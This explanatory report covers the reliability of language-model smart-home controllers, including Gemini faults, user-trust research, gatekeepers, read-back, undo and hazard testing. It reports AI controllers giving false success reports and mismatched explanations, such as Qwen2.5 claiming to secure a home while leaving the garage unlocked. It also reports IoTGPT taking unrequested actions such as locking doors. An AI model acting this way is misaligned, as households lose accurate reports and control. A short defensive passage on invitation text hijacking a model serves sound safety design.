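In early September 2026, dozens of people on Reddit reported that Gemini on their smartwatches had stopped controlling their homes. When they asked it to control the lights, the air conditioning or the vacuum cleaner, Gemini replied that it had done so, but nothing happened. This is a false success report, a controller's statement that it has done something when the device has not changed.

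*Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Gemini failed to control home devices from watches but could still control them from a phone or smart speaker. The Google Home app also still worked on the watches. Most reports came from owners of Google's Pixel Watch, but Samsung and OnePlus watch owners had the problem too. The fault was therefore probably in the route Gemini's commands took from the watches, not in the home devices or the watches' internet connections.

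That still leaves at least two explanations. The model might have written its confirmation without making the tool call, or it might have made a correct call and relayed a success message from other software even though the command was not carried out. A better model would help only in the first case. Google said within two weeks that it had fixed the fault, but none of the reports gives a cause.

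*Gemini for Home just fixed one of its strangest limitations* (Oberoi, 2026) describes an update Google had released on 2 September that let Gemini understand a wider range of home and media commands. The timing is weak evidence that this update caused the fault, because Google's release notes say it ships features and fixes every couple of weeks (Google, 2026). If updates arrive every 14 days, a fault with an unrelated cause has an even chance of starting in the week after one.

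Later that month Gemini began refusing to control some users' homes from their cars. One driver had been turning on the air conditioning this way for months. Now Gemini replied that it "cannot control smart home devices through Google Maps while driving", so the driver knew the air conditioning was still off. Horne (2026), in *Gemini’s rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto*, says the cause is unclear but could be a change on Google's servers.

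### Finding the part that failed

To a user, a misread request, a broken app and a lost internet connection all look like the assistant failing. Users can tell them apart by changing one part at a time and checking whether the fault remains, as the watch owners did when they tried their phones.

*Google Home can once again change smart light colors for you* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in October 2026 people couldn't change the colour of their lights by asking Google's speakers. The colour selector in the Google Home app and users' saved routines also failed. Google gave no cause. Because all three routes failed and the lights came from several manufacturers, the simplest explanation is a fault in software that the routes share. A household that used only fixed routines and no language model would have had the same problem.

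Links between services can also fail. *Amazon Alexa was down* (Younker, 2026) reports that an outage on 23 July 2026 stopped Alexa from connecting to Ring, Amazon's brand of doorbells and alarms. Even a model that understood every request would have been unable to carry out those involving Ring devices during those hours.

A household switches to Gemini through its Google account, so the change affects all its speakers at once. In *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home*, Grush (2026) reports that most devices in his mix of old and new equipment carried over, but one cheap smart plug never worked again. His JBL display stayed on the old assistant because Gemini wasn't yet available for it. It could still control the home, but it failed to understand searches and other general requests more often than before. He advises owners of Sonos speakers to wait, because the switch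 can break Sonos's own commands completely.

Google's published fixes cover the whole range. The table sorts some of them by where the fault probably lay, which in most cases is a guess from the symptoms. It draws on Thurrott's *Google Home Updated with Multiple Gemini Enhancements*, Schenck's *Google is cleaning up Home's messiest bugs* (2026), and two reports by Keverenge, the first being *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands* (2026).

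| Fault | Source of the report | Probable location |
|---|---|---|
| A command for one room reached devices everywhere | Thurrott, after the October 2025 launch | Choice of devices |
| A speaker apologised for not understanding when nobody had spoken | Schenck, 29 October 2026 | Detection of speech |
| Alarms had their volume set to zero | Schenck, 29 October 2026 | Unclear |
| Sleep timers and ordinary timers got mixed up | Schenck, 29 October 2026 | Interpretation of the request |
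| Sleep timers occasionally did not get set | Keverenge, 12 November 2026 | Unclear |
| Live video from older cameras failed | Keverenge, 12 November 2026 | Camera software |
| Gemini lost track of which lights it had just turned off | Keverenge, 25 November 2026 | Conversation history |
| Gemini insisted that nothing was playing when music was on | Keverenge, 25 November 2026 | Information about device states |

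The silent alarm is particularly hard to design a check for. The alarm exists and triggers at the right time, so software that confirms only that it is set would miss the fault. A check on a heated room has the same weakness if it reads the target temperature but not the actual one.

### The improvement in late 2026

Many of Google's changes over the year dealt with consistency. In its notes for 27 May, which Droid Life (2026) reprinted, Google promised a "more consistent and predictable response" to casual requests such as making the living room "a little warmer". The first November update made Gemini refuse fewer complex commands and let it ask a follow-up question when several devices matched a request.

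Speed seems to have changed opinions most. In November, Google finished rolling out faster handling of common commands to everyone in the Gemini for Home early access programme. Steele describes a Reddit user who had put off switching, expected it to be horrible, and was impressed by how quickly the lights responded. Another user said the update had taken their devices from unusable to usable. A colleague of Steele's agreed that timers and lights suddenly felt snappy. Other commenters still complained of mistakes and inconsistency.

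On 3 December, Grush wrote that Gemini had problems at first but worked much better after the late November updates, even on the oldest speakers. He recommended that anyone with only Google speakers switch now.

A year earlier, Jain had predicted that companies would release the new assistants early, collect data and improve them over a few years while users struggled with them. Gemini's progress fits that prediction and was perhaps faster than he expected. It is little evidence for or against his other claim, that the new assistants will never be as accurate as the old ones on basic commands, because none of these writers counted successes and failures.

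### Why complaints do not give a failure rate

Forum threads can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because they don't show how many commands people gave or how many failed. Automated Home reports that, according to an Amazon vice president, tens of millions of people were actively using Alexa+ in early 2026. If 20 million people each gave ten commands a day and 99.9% of the commands succeeded, 200,000 would still fail every day, enough to fill any forum with complaints even though the product worked very well.

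A lack of complaints is also poor evidence of reliability. Some people stop using a feature without telling anyone, and nobody complains about a false success report they haven't noticed. Users are more likely to miss an unchanged heating target in an empty spare room than a lamp that stays off.

Polls on news sites have similar problems. In a poll of 598 votes in Horne's article on the fault in cars, 29% called Gemini in their car too chatty and unreliable, another 18% said they had already switched back to the old assistant, and only 17% liked it or thought it mostly good. But the voters had chosen to open an article about Gemini failing in cars. The poll in Grush's article had 29 votes when he published it, so the 28% who planned to leave Google's platform were about eight people.

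Reviewers are also unusual users. They own far more devices than most people, which makes confusion between devices more likely. They deliberately try new features and write about what is interesting, so they tend to leave out routine successes, such as a lamp turning on correctly.

Usage figures are also ambiguous. The same vice president said people had two to three times as many conversations a week with Alexa+ as with the old Alexa. They may be talking to it more because they like it, as Wroclawski did, but having to repeat a request also adds conversations. At the same failure rate, a household that gives three times as many commands will see three times as many failures.

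### Calibrated trust, over-reliance and disuse

A user's trust in a controller is calibrated when the user expects it to work as often as it does. John Lee and Katrina See set out this idea in *Trust in Automation* (2004), an influential review of research on how people use automatic systems. Over-reliance means depending on a system more than its performance justifies, such as leaving for a winter holiday with only a spoken confirmation that the heating is on. Disuse means avoiding a system for jobs it would do well. Thalberg's decision to turn off Alexa+ is disuse only if Alexa+ would have served him better than the alternative, which he evidently doubted.

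Users need to calibrate their trust separately for each kind of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 85% in SMH-Bench, but it scored 94% on single commands and 64% on automations. A user who expected 85% on every task would double-check single commands unnecessarily and trust automations far too much. Fluent speech probably makes this worse, because an assistant sounds equally confident whether it is dimming a lamp or writing a rule for the boiler.

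Trust also goes out of date when an assistant's reliability changes. Suppose somebody has given 100 commands to an assistant that gets 80% right, and an update then raises this to 98%. After another 100 commands, if they judge it by all their experience, they will still expect it to get only about 89% right. Somebody who gave up before the update has no new experience to learn from, so their distrust may last for years. The watch owners had the opposite problem, since they had learned from months of successful commands to trust a confirmation that had recently become worthless.

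### Mistakes that people accept

Chiang, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Design Space of User-System Communication for Smart-home Routine Assistants*, studied how people react when an automatic home gets things wrong. Twenty people in Taiwan, aged 20 to 33, acted out short scenes in a laboratory furnished as a living room. In each scene, a participant intended to turn on a particular appliance, such as the air conditioner. Participants believed a system with a ceiling camera was predicting their intentions, but researchers were operating the appliances.

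Each participant acted out 12 scenes and explained their reactions. The system sometimes acted too early or too late, or turned on the wrong thing. It notified the participant before acting, afterwards or not at all. Many of its messages included a confidence level, such as "I have 20% confidence that you want to turn on the AC".

Participants often accepted a wrong action if they could see a reason for it. One forgave the system for confusing two appliances, since their remote controls were next to each other. Another, who got the television when he wanted the air conditioner, decided the system had predicted what he would do next. Participants disliked silent actions, which frightened some of them, and wanted the system to ask before doing anything dangerous or hard to undo.

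Stated confidence changed how participants judged the same mistake. They mostly forgave an error that came with low confidence, and they were most dissatisfied when the system had been highly confident and wrong. But when a correct action came with low confidence, some participants attributed it to luck. One wondered whether "20%" meant the system was 80% sure of the opposite.

These reactions come from young volunteers who spent about 90 minutes in somebody else's living room, where mistakes had no real consequences. The system was also guessing at unspoken wishes. People are probably less forgiving when they have asked for something explicitly, so the reactions may not apply to cases like Tuohy's. The finding about confidence seems more likely to apply, because a false report of success is a wrong statement made with complete confidence.

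Chiang and colleagues point out that if users don't correct a wrong action because it looks reasonable, a system that learns from them may treat it as right. Some participants also adapted to the system. One stared at the light because he thought this would raise the system's confidence that he wanted it on. Language models are especially likely to make plausible mistakes, and a household that wanted its guest room at 21 °C may never correct a setting of 19 °C.

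Of the eleven participants who said how quickly such a system should learn their habits, nine expected it to do so within a week, including two who gave it only three days. Some said they would be more patient if they knew from the start that learning took longer.

Research in real homes over a longer period had similar results. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), Rayoung Yang and Mark Newman interviewed 23 people who lived with the Nest thermostat, ten of whom also kept diaries for three weeks. People liked the thermostat overall but found its learning less useful than they had expected. It couldn't infer why someone had changed the temperature, and users had trouble understanding how it behaved.

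Neither study involved a language model. The user trials of Sasha and IoTGPT did, but both were too short for users' trust to stabilise. Despite their limits, the reviews are better evidence of longer experience with controllers run by language models.

### Erratic failures and false reports

A rule that always fails in the same circumstances does limited damage to trust. A family may need weeks to discover that the heating won't come on if they return after two in the afternoon, but once they know, they can turn it on by hand on those days and rely on the rule the rest of the time.

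Users learn much less from experience when failures vary. A controller that fails at random on 14% of requests has about a one in twenty chance of completing twenty in a row. Twenty successes therefore can't rule out a 14% failure rate with much confidence, and ruling out a 1% rate to the same standard takes about 300 successes. Few households will make the same request 300 times before Google or Amazon changes the software.

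Erratic failures also leave the user without a workaround. Tuohy couldn't learn to avoid the phrase that broke her coffee routine if the same phrase sometimes worked, and she couldn't tell from the assistant's varying excuses what to fix. Users in this position will probably either stop using the assistant or check everything it does, and pressing the button on the coffee machine is easier than checking.

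The watch fault, by contrast, seems to have been quite regular for the people it affected, so they could easily have learned to use their phones instead. The damage came from the false confirmation, which hid the failure from them, whereas Tuohy knew at once that there would be no coffee.

Households can rely more on a controller's confirmations if it reports its failures, even if it fails just as often. Suppose three controllers each fail on 50 requests out of 1,000. The first reports every failure, so its confirmations are always true and nobody needs to check them. The second reports 40 of the 50, so ten of its 960 confirmations, or about 1%, are false. The third reports none, so 50 of its 1,000 confirmations, or 5%, are false, and the household's best policy is to check everything that matters.

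A false report does more harm the later the household discovers it. If the controller reports on Monday that it couldn't schedule the heating for Zoe's visit, the household has until Friday to arrange it another way. If it falsely confirms the schedule, they will probably find out when she arrives at half past five and the room is at 14 °C. They may then doubt every earlier confirmation, including the true ones, because the false one sounded the same. A controller can avoid many of these false reports by reading back the device's state before it confirms anything.

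Households that switch to Gemini can't return to Google Assistant, and Google plans to retire Assistant from its speakers and displays on 2 August 2027. After then, some people who have lost trust in Gemini will keep using it because the alternative is to replace their speakers, so the number of active users will be an even poorer measure of trust.

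## Dividing the work between the model and fixed rules

To warm the spare room before a guest arrives, the controller has to find the visit in the calendar, choose a temperature, start the heating in time and keep the pipes from freezing whatever else happens. A language model helps with the calendar and the temperature, because they depend on what words mean. Ordinary code is better at starting the heating and preventing frost, because these should happen the same way every time. A designer can therefore choose the model or fixed rules for each job rather than for the whole house.

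### Four questions for each job

1. How often does the job repeat? Even rare errors add up over many runs, so a decision that recurs in the same form should become a rule, even if a model helped to write it.
2. How much interpretation does it need? If a sensor reading or a set phrase settles the matter, a model adds only delay and a chance of error. If the wording varies, or the answer depends on a calendar entry, somebody writing rules would have to foresee every case.
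3. How bad is an error? The worst plausible error matters more here than the usual one.
4. Can the household undo it? This includes whether anybody would notice in time.

Whether a model should make the decision depends on how repetitive the job is and how much interpretation it needs. The severity of a possible mistake and how easily it could be reversed determine which checks a command must pass before it reaches a device. The table applies these questions to five jobs in a typical home.

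| Job | Repeats | Interpretation | Worst plausible error | Undo | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning on a light | Many times a day | Usually none | Somebody is left in the dark | At once | Code handles known phrases, the model handles the rest |
| Heating schedule | Daily | Some when setting it up, then none | A cold house or weeks of waste | Slowly | The model drafts a rule, a person approves it, code runs it |
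| Frost limit | Constantly | None | Burst pipes | No | Fixed code that the model cannot change |
| Private calendar entry | A few times a week | Names, dates, "the usual time" | A missed appointment | Easily, if somebody notices | The model writes it, code displays it and offers to remove it |
| Invitation to others | Occasionally | The same, plus whom to invite | The wrong people get private details or change their plans | Only partly | The model drafts it, a person approves it, code sends it |

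How to divide the work between the model and fixed rules depends on the home. If a frail person uses a steep staircase at night, the light over it needs a motion sensor and a fixed rule, because the person could fall before a language model responds.

In many calendar programs, the only difference between creating a private entry and sending an invitation is a list of guests, and saving the entry may email them all. A designer should give the model one function that creates entries without guests and a separate one that prepares invitations. With a single function, the model could add one extra argument to a private entry, which is easy to delete, and send a message that several people read before anyone notices the mistake.

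### Known commands go to code first

The simplest way to combine fixed rules with a model is to try a template matcher first and call the model only when no template fits, as Home Assistant does by default. Suppose a household gives 20 commands a day and templates handle 16 of them correctly. If the model has a 94% chance of getting each of the other four right, at least one command fails on 22% of days, compared with 71% if the model handles all 20.

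Templates are also faster than a model. When Home Assistant first let models control devices, in June 2024, its developers wrote that they could not expect anybody to wait eight seconds for a light to turn on.

Templates can match commands they shouldn't. For example, one that looks for "turn off the lights" anywhere in a sentence will act immediately on "turn off the lights when the film ends". The matcher should accept a command only if the whole sentence fits a template, and pass everything else to the model. The model also needs a record of what the code has done, or it can't interpret "a bit dimmer" after a command it never received. Even then, the household will notice that some phrasings get a faster response than others for no obvious reason.

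### A model that drafts a rule for approval

For a job that repeats, a model can turn a spoken request into a rule for a person to check. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the gap between natural user expression with complex automation programming*, describe AwareAuto, an early system that does this, from Tsinghua University in China. It first combines the user's speech, position and gestures into a sentence. For example, the sentence might say that the user is sitting on the sofa, pointing at the ceiling light and asking for it to come on "when I sit here". A language model turns this into a plain-language rule that pairs triggers with actions. The user can read and correct the rule before the model converts it into device commands or explains why the home can't carry it out.

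AwareAuto got 91.7% right in a test on 205 complicated rules that people had requested in a living room. It scored 96% on rules with branches, such as a different light colour if it is raining, but 60% on the ten rules that combined several kinds of difficulty. The dataset was too small to set some of it aside for a separate test, so the overall score may overstate its accuracy.

In one failure, a user wanted the curtains closed "when I sleep on the sofa at noon", and the model left out "at noon". In another, a user asked for "the light next to me" to turn on when they were reading. The model chose the light nearest the user at the time of the request, so the rule would have turned on that same light wherever the user later read.

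A careful reader could find both of these mistakes in the plain-language rule. Other mistakes arise later, when the rule is converted to device commands. When Shi and colleagues corrected the plain-language rules by hand before this conversion, about 7% still failed. Some commands used sensor functions that did not exist, and one replaced applause with a snap of the fingers. A person can therefore approve a correct sentence and get a faulty rule. The approval screen should show a description that ordinary code generates from the finished rule, which is what will run.

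Ten people also used AwareAuto in a virtual living room, where they created 50 of the most complicated kind of rule. Of these, 38 needed no corrections, and none took more than five rounds of input. However, the researchers had told them what each rule should achieve and required them to continue until it worked. People at home have a vaguer idea of what they want and can stop whenever a rule looks right. AwareAuto also did not check new rules for conflicts with existing ones.

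With this arrangement, the model's variability no longer affects the home once the household has approved the rule. But the household has to check the rule first, and the studies of rule bugs found that people do this poorly. The arrangement therefore suits a heating schedule, which might need one approval a season, much better than a lamp.

### Reusing solutions that worked

People in a household also repeat requests in wording that varies too much for a fixed rule. Somebody may ask for "a good room to sleep in" one night and say "get the bedroom ready" the next. In January 2026, *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* introduced IoTGPT, a system that stores its solutions so that it doesn't have to start again each time.

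IoTGPT works in three stages. The model first splits a request into subtasks, such as lowering the air conditioner's temperature and dimming the bedside light. It then writes the device commands for each subtask, leaving blanks for values the user did not give. Finally, it fills in the blanks from a table of the user's preferences. IoTGPT tries the commands in a virtual copy of the home, and if one produces an error, the model revises the faulty part. The user reviews the result once, at the end, and the system saves the subtasks for later.

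When a new request arrives, IoTGPT looks for stored requests with a similar meaning. If it finds a matching subtask, it reuses the commands instead of generating new ones. It saves subtasks separately from whole requests, so the air conditioner commands from a request about the bedroom can also be used for a request to keep the kitchen cool.

The researchers gave IoTGPT 97 tasks in a simulated home with 26 devices, using four different models. With an empty memory, it completed up to 84% of the tasks. They then reworded the tasks and reran them with the memory filled. The success rate rose by as much as 18%, and with GPT-4o the average delay fell by 34% and the cost by 25%. The second run tests only whether IoTGPT recognises an old task in new words. This fairly resembles a family with settled habits, but it gives little idea of how much the memory would help with really new requests.

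Extra commands were the most common side effect. With an empty memory, IoTGPT did more than the reference answer required on 8 to 22% of tasks, depending on the model. For example, when told to save energy if nobody was home, it also locked the door. Many households would welcome this, but it would lock out a teenager who had left without a key.

In a separate trial, 15 people created three automations with IoTGPT, with the older system SAGE and with Samsung's ordinary SmartThings app, in which users pick triggers and actions from menus. For the simplest automation, lighting the dining room when the fridge opened, the app took about as long as IoTGPT with an empty memory, and the difference was not statistically significant. So a model saves little time on a rule that is easy to state. The app was slower when users had to think of six or more devices to include. SAGE was quicker on the harder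 tasks than on the easy one, but only because it ignored the trigger and acted immediately.

Filling the memory in advance reduced IoTGPT's times by roughly 70%. It also makes the controller more predictable, since the same request is more likely to lead to the same commands. However, a stored mistake persists like a faulty rule and is harder to find, because nobody reads the memory. The search for similar requests can also go wrong. "Heat the spare room when Zoe arrives" and "heat the spare room before Zoe arrives" are nearly identical in wording and probably close on IoTGPT's numerical measure of meaning, but with the first, the room is still cold when she arrives. A controller that reuses solutions should let the household see and delete them, and should compare times, rooms and devices exactly.

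IoTGPT relies on the user to catch unsafe commands during the final review. One participant who saw SAGE raise the television's volume to 100 said there should be a safeguard. The IoTGPT paper suggests that later versions could, for example, automatically limit the volume to 50.

### A rule that asks the model one question

Another way to confine a model is to put it inside a rule. Home Assistant describes an automation for somebody who dislikes country music. Each time the song changes, fixed code sends the new song's details to a model and asks whether the song is country. If the reply begins with "yes", the code skips the song. Any other reply, including a confused one, leaves the music playing. A wrong answer means the listener hears a country song or misses a song that isn't country.

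This arrangement would suit William and Jenny, the couple who keep their dining room at 17 °C and warm it to 21 °C for guests. At four each afternoon, code could send the model that evening's calendar entries and ask whether guests are coming to dinner. The code would set the room to 21 °C if the answer was "yes" and to 17 °C for any other answer. The model can still misread "neighbours round, 7ish", but it cannot choose 35 °C, heat the wrong room or fail to turn the heating down the next day.

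The drawback is that somebody has to choose the possible answers beforehand. A yes-or-no question doesn't cover a convalescent relative who needs 22 °C in every room. The couple could add a third answer for that, and a fourth for babies, but eventually they would be trying to foresee every visitor, the problem that led them to use a model.

### A model that acts within limits

When a household wants the model to act freely on a wide range of requests, a deterministic gatekeeper, written in ordinary code, can check each command against fixed limits before it reaches a device. For *Speaking to the Edge*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, Hewitt (2026) built such a gatekeeper into a voice assistant that runs entirely on a computer in the home.

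Hewitt first tested three small models, Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Cogito, without a gatekeeper, giving them the commands "flood my house" and "set my house on fire". All three left every device alone and explained why, and she concludes that they have built-in safety constraints. Two commands are weak evidence for this. The simulated home had nothing that could easily start a flood or a fire, and Qwen2.5 gave the lack of a suitable device as one of its reasons for refusing the flood command. Both commands also stated the harm openly, whereas in the robot tests described earlier, even much stronger models often caused harm when the instruction sounded ordinary but the circumstances made it dangerous.

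In response to an ordinary request, Qwen2.5 turned on the security camera, locked the front door and set the garage lock to "unlocked", then reported that it had "Enabled security measures to guard the home". The garage was already unlocked, so this made the house no less secure, but the resident would have gone to bed believing that the model had secured the garage. Hewitt found that the explanation did not match the action in 12 of 390 replies, or 3%.

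She also found that limits written into a prompt are fragile. In her prompt, she instructed Gemma 3 to return an empty answer if no device suited the command. With this instruction, the model handled 98% of commands correctly in a home with only lights, where the right response was usually to do nothing. When she removed it, the score fell to 21% because the model adjusted lights unrelated to the request.

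### What the gatekeeper checks

The gatekeeper has two parts, a file that lists what each device may do and a short program that compares every proposed command with the list. These entries are adapted from the thesis:

```
heating:           on or off
  temperature:     14 to 35 °C, in steps of 0.5
front-door lock:   locked or unlocked
bedroom window:    open or closed
speaker content:   any text
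```

The program rejects any device, function or value that is not in the file. It checks each part of a command separately, so it can let a lamp turn on while rejecting an impossible colour. It can't check open-ended values such as song names, and leaves those to the speaker's software.

Hewitt tested the whole system by playing 390 recorded commands, some with music or television in the background, from a laptop to a small microphone unit 40 cm away. One model transcribed the speech, Qwen2.5 proposed device settings, and the gatekeeper checked them. The gatekeeper blocked all or part of 35 commands, about 9%.

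| Reason for the block | Commands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value not among the options | 16 | Locking a window that can only open or close |
| Function the device doesn't have | 12 | A "pause" setting on the speaker |
| Number outside the range | 5 | Air conditioning at 95 °C |
| Device that doesn't exist | 2 | Opening a window in a guest room |

Most of these commands were impossible to carry out rather than dangerous. On a real window with no lock, the command would have done nothing or returned an error. Hewitt points out that blocking such commands keeps the system's record of the home accurate. Otherwise the model would treat the window as locked in every later decision.

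After the gatekeeper's checks, 82% of outcomes were valid, including cases where the system correctly made no change because the user had asked for something the limits forbid. The other 18%, or 70 commands, ended wrongly. Some were presumably sensible requests that the model had put in an invalid form, and others were valid commands that were not what the user wanted. The test phrases were often odd ("siri i command to set the aircon to 95"), so the system might do better in a real household. Even so, at that rate it would fail several times a day, so Hewitt's judgement that it is ready for real-world use seems generous.

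The gatekeeper, which the thesis calls a safety guarantee, stops any command outside the list from reaching a device, provided the code and the list are correct. Commands on the list can still be unsafe. "Unlocked" is an allowed value for the garage, so the gatekeeper would have passed the reply that gave this value with the stated aim of guarding the home.

### What it blocks wrongly

A strict check also stops commands whose meaning is clear. Hewitt gives the example of a model that writes `living_room_lamp` when the list has `living_room_light`, and points out that "locked" for a window was probably an attempt at "closed". She doesn't count these cases, so the thesis gives no rate of wrongful blocks. A designer who wants one would have to review the blocked commands and mark those a sensible person would have carried out.

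She suggests that the gatekeeper could fix errors by matching similar names, moving a number to the nearest allowed value, or returning the error to the model for another try. Retrying is the most flexible option, but it takes longer and could repeat endlessly, so it needs a limit on attempts.

Automatically repairing an invalid command can turn a harmless rejection into an error. Suppose an American visitor asks for 68 degrees, meaning Fahrenheit, which is 20 °C. The gatekeeper rejects 68 °C. If it moved the number to the nearest allowed value, it would set the heating to 35 °C. Matching similar names carries the same risk, because a request to open a guest-room window that isn't in the system might open the living-room window. Code can safely change the text "20" into the number 20, but it should ask before changing the room or the temperature.

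The system can also report a blocked action as successful. In Hewitt's system, the model writes its spoken explanation together with the proposed settings, before the gatekeeper has checked them. Unless other code replaces the explanation, the user may hear that the window is locked after the gatekeeper has refused to lock it. The system should therefore wait for the result of the check before it speaks.

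### Why a limit can't choose the temperature

Suppose William and Jenny never want their dining room below 15 °C or above 24 °C. The gatekeeper lets a proposed temperature *t* through if

15 ≤ *t* ≤ 24

If the model proposes 35 °C, the check fails because the limit is 24 °C. Proposals of 17 °C and 21 °C both pass, whether or not there are guests. The right setting is 21 °C on a night with guests and 17 °C on an ordinary night, so the check can't detect when the model has chosen the wrong one of the two.

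Narrowing the range to 20 to 24 °C would block the wrong setting on guest nights, but it would also block the right setting on all other nights. The range has to include every temperature the household ever wants, so it can't exclude a setting that is wrong on one night but right on another. The couple could add a condition that raises the minimum when the calendar shows a guest, but then something has to interpret the calendar, and the error can occur at that step instead.

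The household's limits should usually be tighter than the manufacturer's range, which describes what the device can do. With Hewitt's range of 14 to 35 °C, for example, the gatekeeper would accept 35 °C.

A gatekeeper also cannot provide the frost limit. In the thesis, the lowest heating target is 14 °C, but "off" is also an allowed setting, so the model could turn the heating off in January without breaking a rule. Removing "off" from the list would not be enough, because the gatekeeper acts only when a command arrives. If the heating stopped and no command came, it would do nothing, and the pipes could freeze. Frost protection needs code that reads the temperature continuously and turns on the heat by itself, preferably inside the thermostat.

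Commands that are safe individually can also cause harm together. Switching a heat pump on and off every minute, for example, may damage it, so the gatekeeper should limit how often a setting can change. Hewitt also proposes rules about combinations, such as keeping the security system on at night, permissions for different users, and letting a tap on a smartwatch authorise a risky action. She didn't test these ideas, and they would add to the work of maintaining the list, which somebody has to write by hand for each home and update for every new device.

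### Access to chosen devices only

Denying the model access to a device is stronger protection than checking its commands to that device. Home Assistant lets owners choose which devices a model can reach. Its original set of functions for models, from 2024, let them control devices and retrieve information about them, but not create automations or do other administration. The developers also kept the set small because models, especially small ones, make more mistakes when they have many functions to choose from.

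The code that carries out commands should refuse any device that is not listed in the prompt. Leaving a device out of the prompt is not enough, because a model can guess a name like `front_door_lock`. Access can also be limited to certain actions. A model that can lock the front door but not unlock it can still lock up at bedtime, and the worst mistake it can make with the door is to lock somebody out.

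Excluding a device from the assistant's control means that the assistant will turn down some reasonable requests. A household that excludes the oven, for example, can't ask the assistant to preheat it on the way home. Many people would accept that for an oven but find it absurd for a lamp, so the owner should be able to decide for each device.

### Confirmation, reading back and undo

The controller should ask for confirmation before taking actions that the household can't reverse, such as sending an invitation or unlocking a door for somebody outside. Ordinary code should write the question from the command itself. If the user sees "Send 'Dinner, Friday 11 December, 19:00' to Zoe Brown and Zoe Baker?", they can notice that the command includes an extra Zoe. A question written by the model, such as "Shall I invite Zoe?", could hide the mistake. Once the user agrees, the code should send exactly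 what it displayed, without another call to the model.

Each extra question makes people less likely to read the next one. If a controller asks before dimming a lamp, its users learn to say yes automatically, and they will probably do the same when it asks about the front door.

Reading back means code checks the device after a command and bases the spoken reply on what it finds. The device may report the new setting, report a different one, or not answer. If a thermostat doesn't answer, the controller should say that it sent the command but the thermostat has not confirmed it. Heating also needs a later check of the room's temperature, in case the boiler is broken. If Zoe's room is at 14 °C when the heating starts at 4:00, code can check it again at 4:30. If the room is no warmer, the code can alert somebody while there is still an hour to find a heater.

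Reading back a device's setting can show whether a command worked, but not whether the value was right. The household can catch a wrong value only if the reply states it, as in "The dining room is set to 17 degrees", rather than just "Done!"

To offer undo, the controller has to save the devices' settings before it changes them. If "make it cosy" alters six devices, one request should restore all six. The code should restore a device only if it still has the value that the controller gave it. Otherwise, undo could cancel a change that somebody else has since made by hand. For rules and stored solutions, undo means switching them off and reversing what they have already done.

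Undo works well for lights and private calendar entries. It works less well for heating, which takes an hour to correct, and it doesn't help once someone has read an invitation. A short delay helps with messages. If code holds every invitation for five minutes, the user can cancel one addressed to the wrong person before it goes out.

### Text from outside the household

A calendar may contain entries that other people wrote, and a model can mistake text in a message or an invitation for instructions from its user. The best defence is to keep such text away from anything that can act. One model call, which has no tools, reads the invitation and can only fill in a fixed form with the visitor's name, the date and the arrival time. Ordinary code checks that the date and time are valid, and that the name is short and matches someone in the address book. A separate call, which can control the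 heating, receives only the completed form.

The invitation can at most put a wrong value in the form. The spare room might warm up on the wrong day, but the front door stays locked because the form doesn't refer to it. If a design can't separate the two calls, code can disable the risky functions as soon as outside text enters the prompt, or require the user to confirm each use.

The form also loses information. If Zoe writes that she has been ill and feels the cold, the heating call won't receive this unless the form has a place for it. The designer can add a field with a few allowed answers, such as "normal" and "needs extra warmth", which passes on the useful part of the message without its wording.

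### Manual control and lost connections

Every device needs a manual control that works without the model, the hub or the internet, such as a wall switch for a lamp or a thermostat dial for heating. The manual setting should also take priority for a while. Otherwise, Jenny could turn the dining room down to 17 °C and the controller could raise it again ten minutes later because it is still heating the room for expected guests. A common solution is to keep her setting until the next scheduled change, while still enforcing the frost limit.

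When the internet connection fails, the controller can't reach a model in the cloud, and often can't reach the speech recognition either. The heating schedule should keep running, because a copy is stored in the thermostat or the hub. Simple commands can still work if the template matcher and speech recognition run in the house. For everything else, the controller should promptly tell the user that it can't connect, so that they can use the switch instead.

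Commands that are waiting when the connection fails need an expiry time. A six o'clock request to warm the bathroom makes no sense if it arrives at eleven, after everybody has gone to bed. Code should discard it and tell the household. The connection can also fail after a device has started, blocking the command to stop it. When the model turns on a heater for an hour, it should therefore include the turn-off time in the first command, so that the heater can turn off without further contact.

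Running the model at home removes the dependence on the internet. Hewitt's system took an average of 2.7 seconds to change a device after a command ended, including a one-second wait to check that the speaker had finished. It needed a powerful graphics card with 24 GB of memory, and she still had to compress the language model to fit it beside the speech recogniser. A home computer can also crash, so the home still needs the switch, the stored schedule and the frost limit.

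## Testing a controller before release and after every update

To find out whether a frost limit will protect the pipes, a developer has to cause the failure it is meant to handle. The developer should therefore design tests by starting with the harm a controller could do. Everyday commands mostly involve lamps, so a test set drawn only from them could miss the more serious harms.

### A list of hazards

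| Hazard | How it could happen | Safeguard | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold room with an infant or frail resident | The model picks a low target, or says the heating is on when it is off | Minimum temperature in fixed code, alarm to a named person | Code rejects every lower target, and the alarm reaches the person when testers switch off the boiler |
| Frozen pipes | The heating is off, or a sensor sticks at 19 °C | Frost limit inside the thermostat, second sensor | The thermostat heats with the hub disconnected and one sensor stuck |
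| Overheating | The model sends 68 °F as 68 °C, or a lost connection blocks the command to stop | Maximum temperature, turn-off time in the first command | The heater stops on time after testers cut the connection |
| Unlocked door | The model misreads a request or obeys text in an invitation | The model has no unlock function | Code refuses every unlock command that testers send |
| Missed medical appointment | The model enters the wrong date, or the alarm has no volume | Code reads the date back, second reminder by phone | The right day appears in every date format, and a microphone picks up the alarm |

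Testers can check the safeguards without waiting for the model to make a mistake. They can replace the model with a short program that sends the worst commands they can think of, thousands of times, and check that none gets through.

### How often each failure may happen

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* leaves safety out of its overall score because a good average can hide rare disasters. Its example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%. The paper scores safety separately, by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of the violations and subtracting the result from 1. Severity is 0.25 for a low-level violation and 1 for a serious one. But a controller with serious violations on 1% of tasks then scores 0.99, the same as one with low-level violations on 4%.

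Each level of severity needs its own limit, and a good average shouldn't make up for failing to meet one. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, describes reliability profiles, which are documents that vouch for AI agents in banks. Under the draft, an agent that fails a minimum safety requirement would not get a profile, even if its average performance is high.

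The limits below are only an illustration, for a household that gives 20 commands a day.

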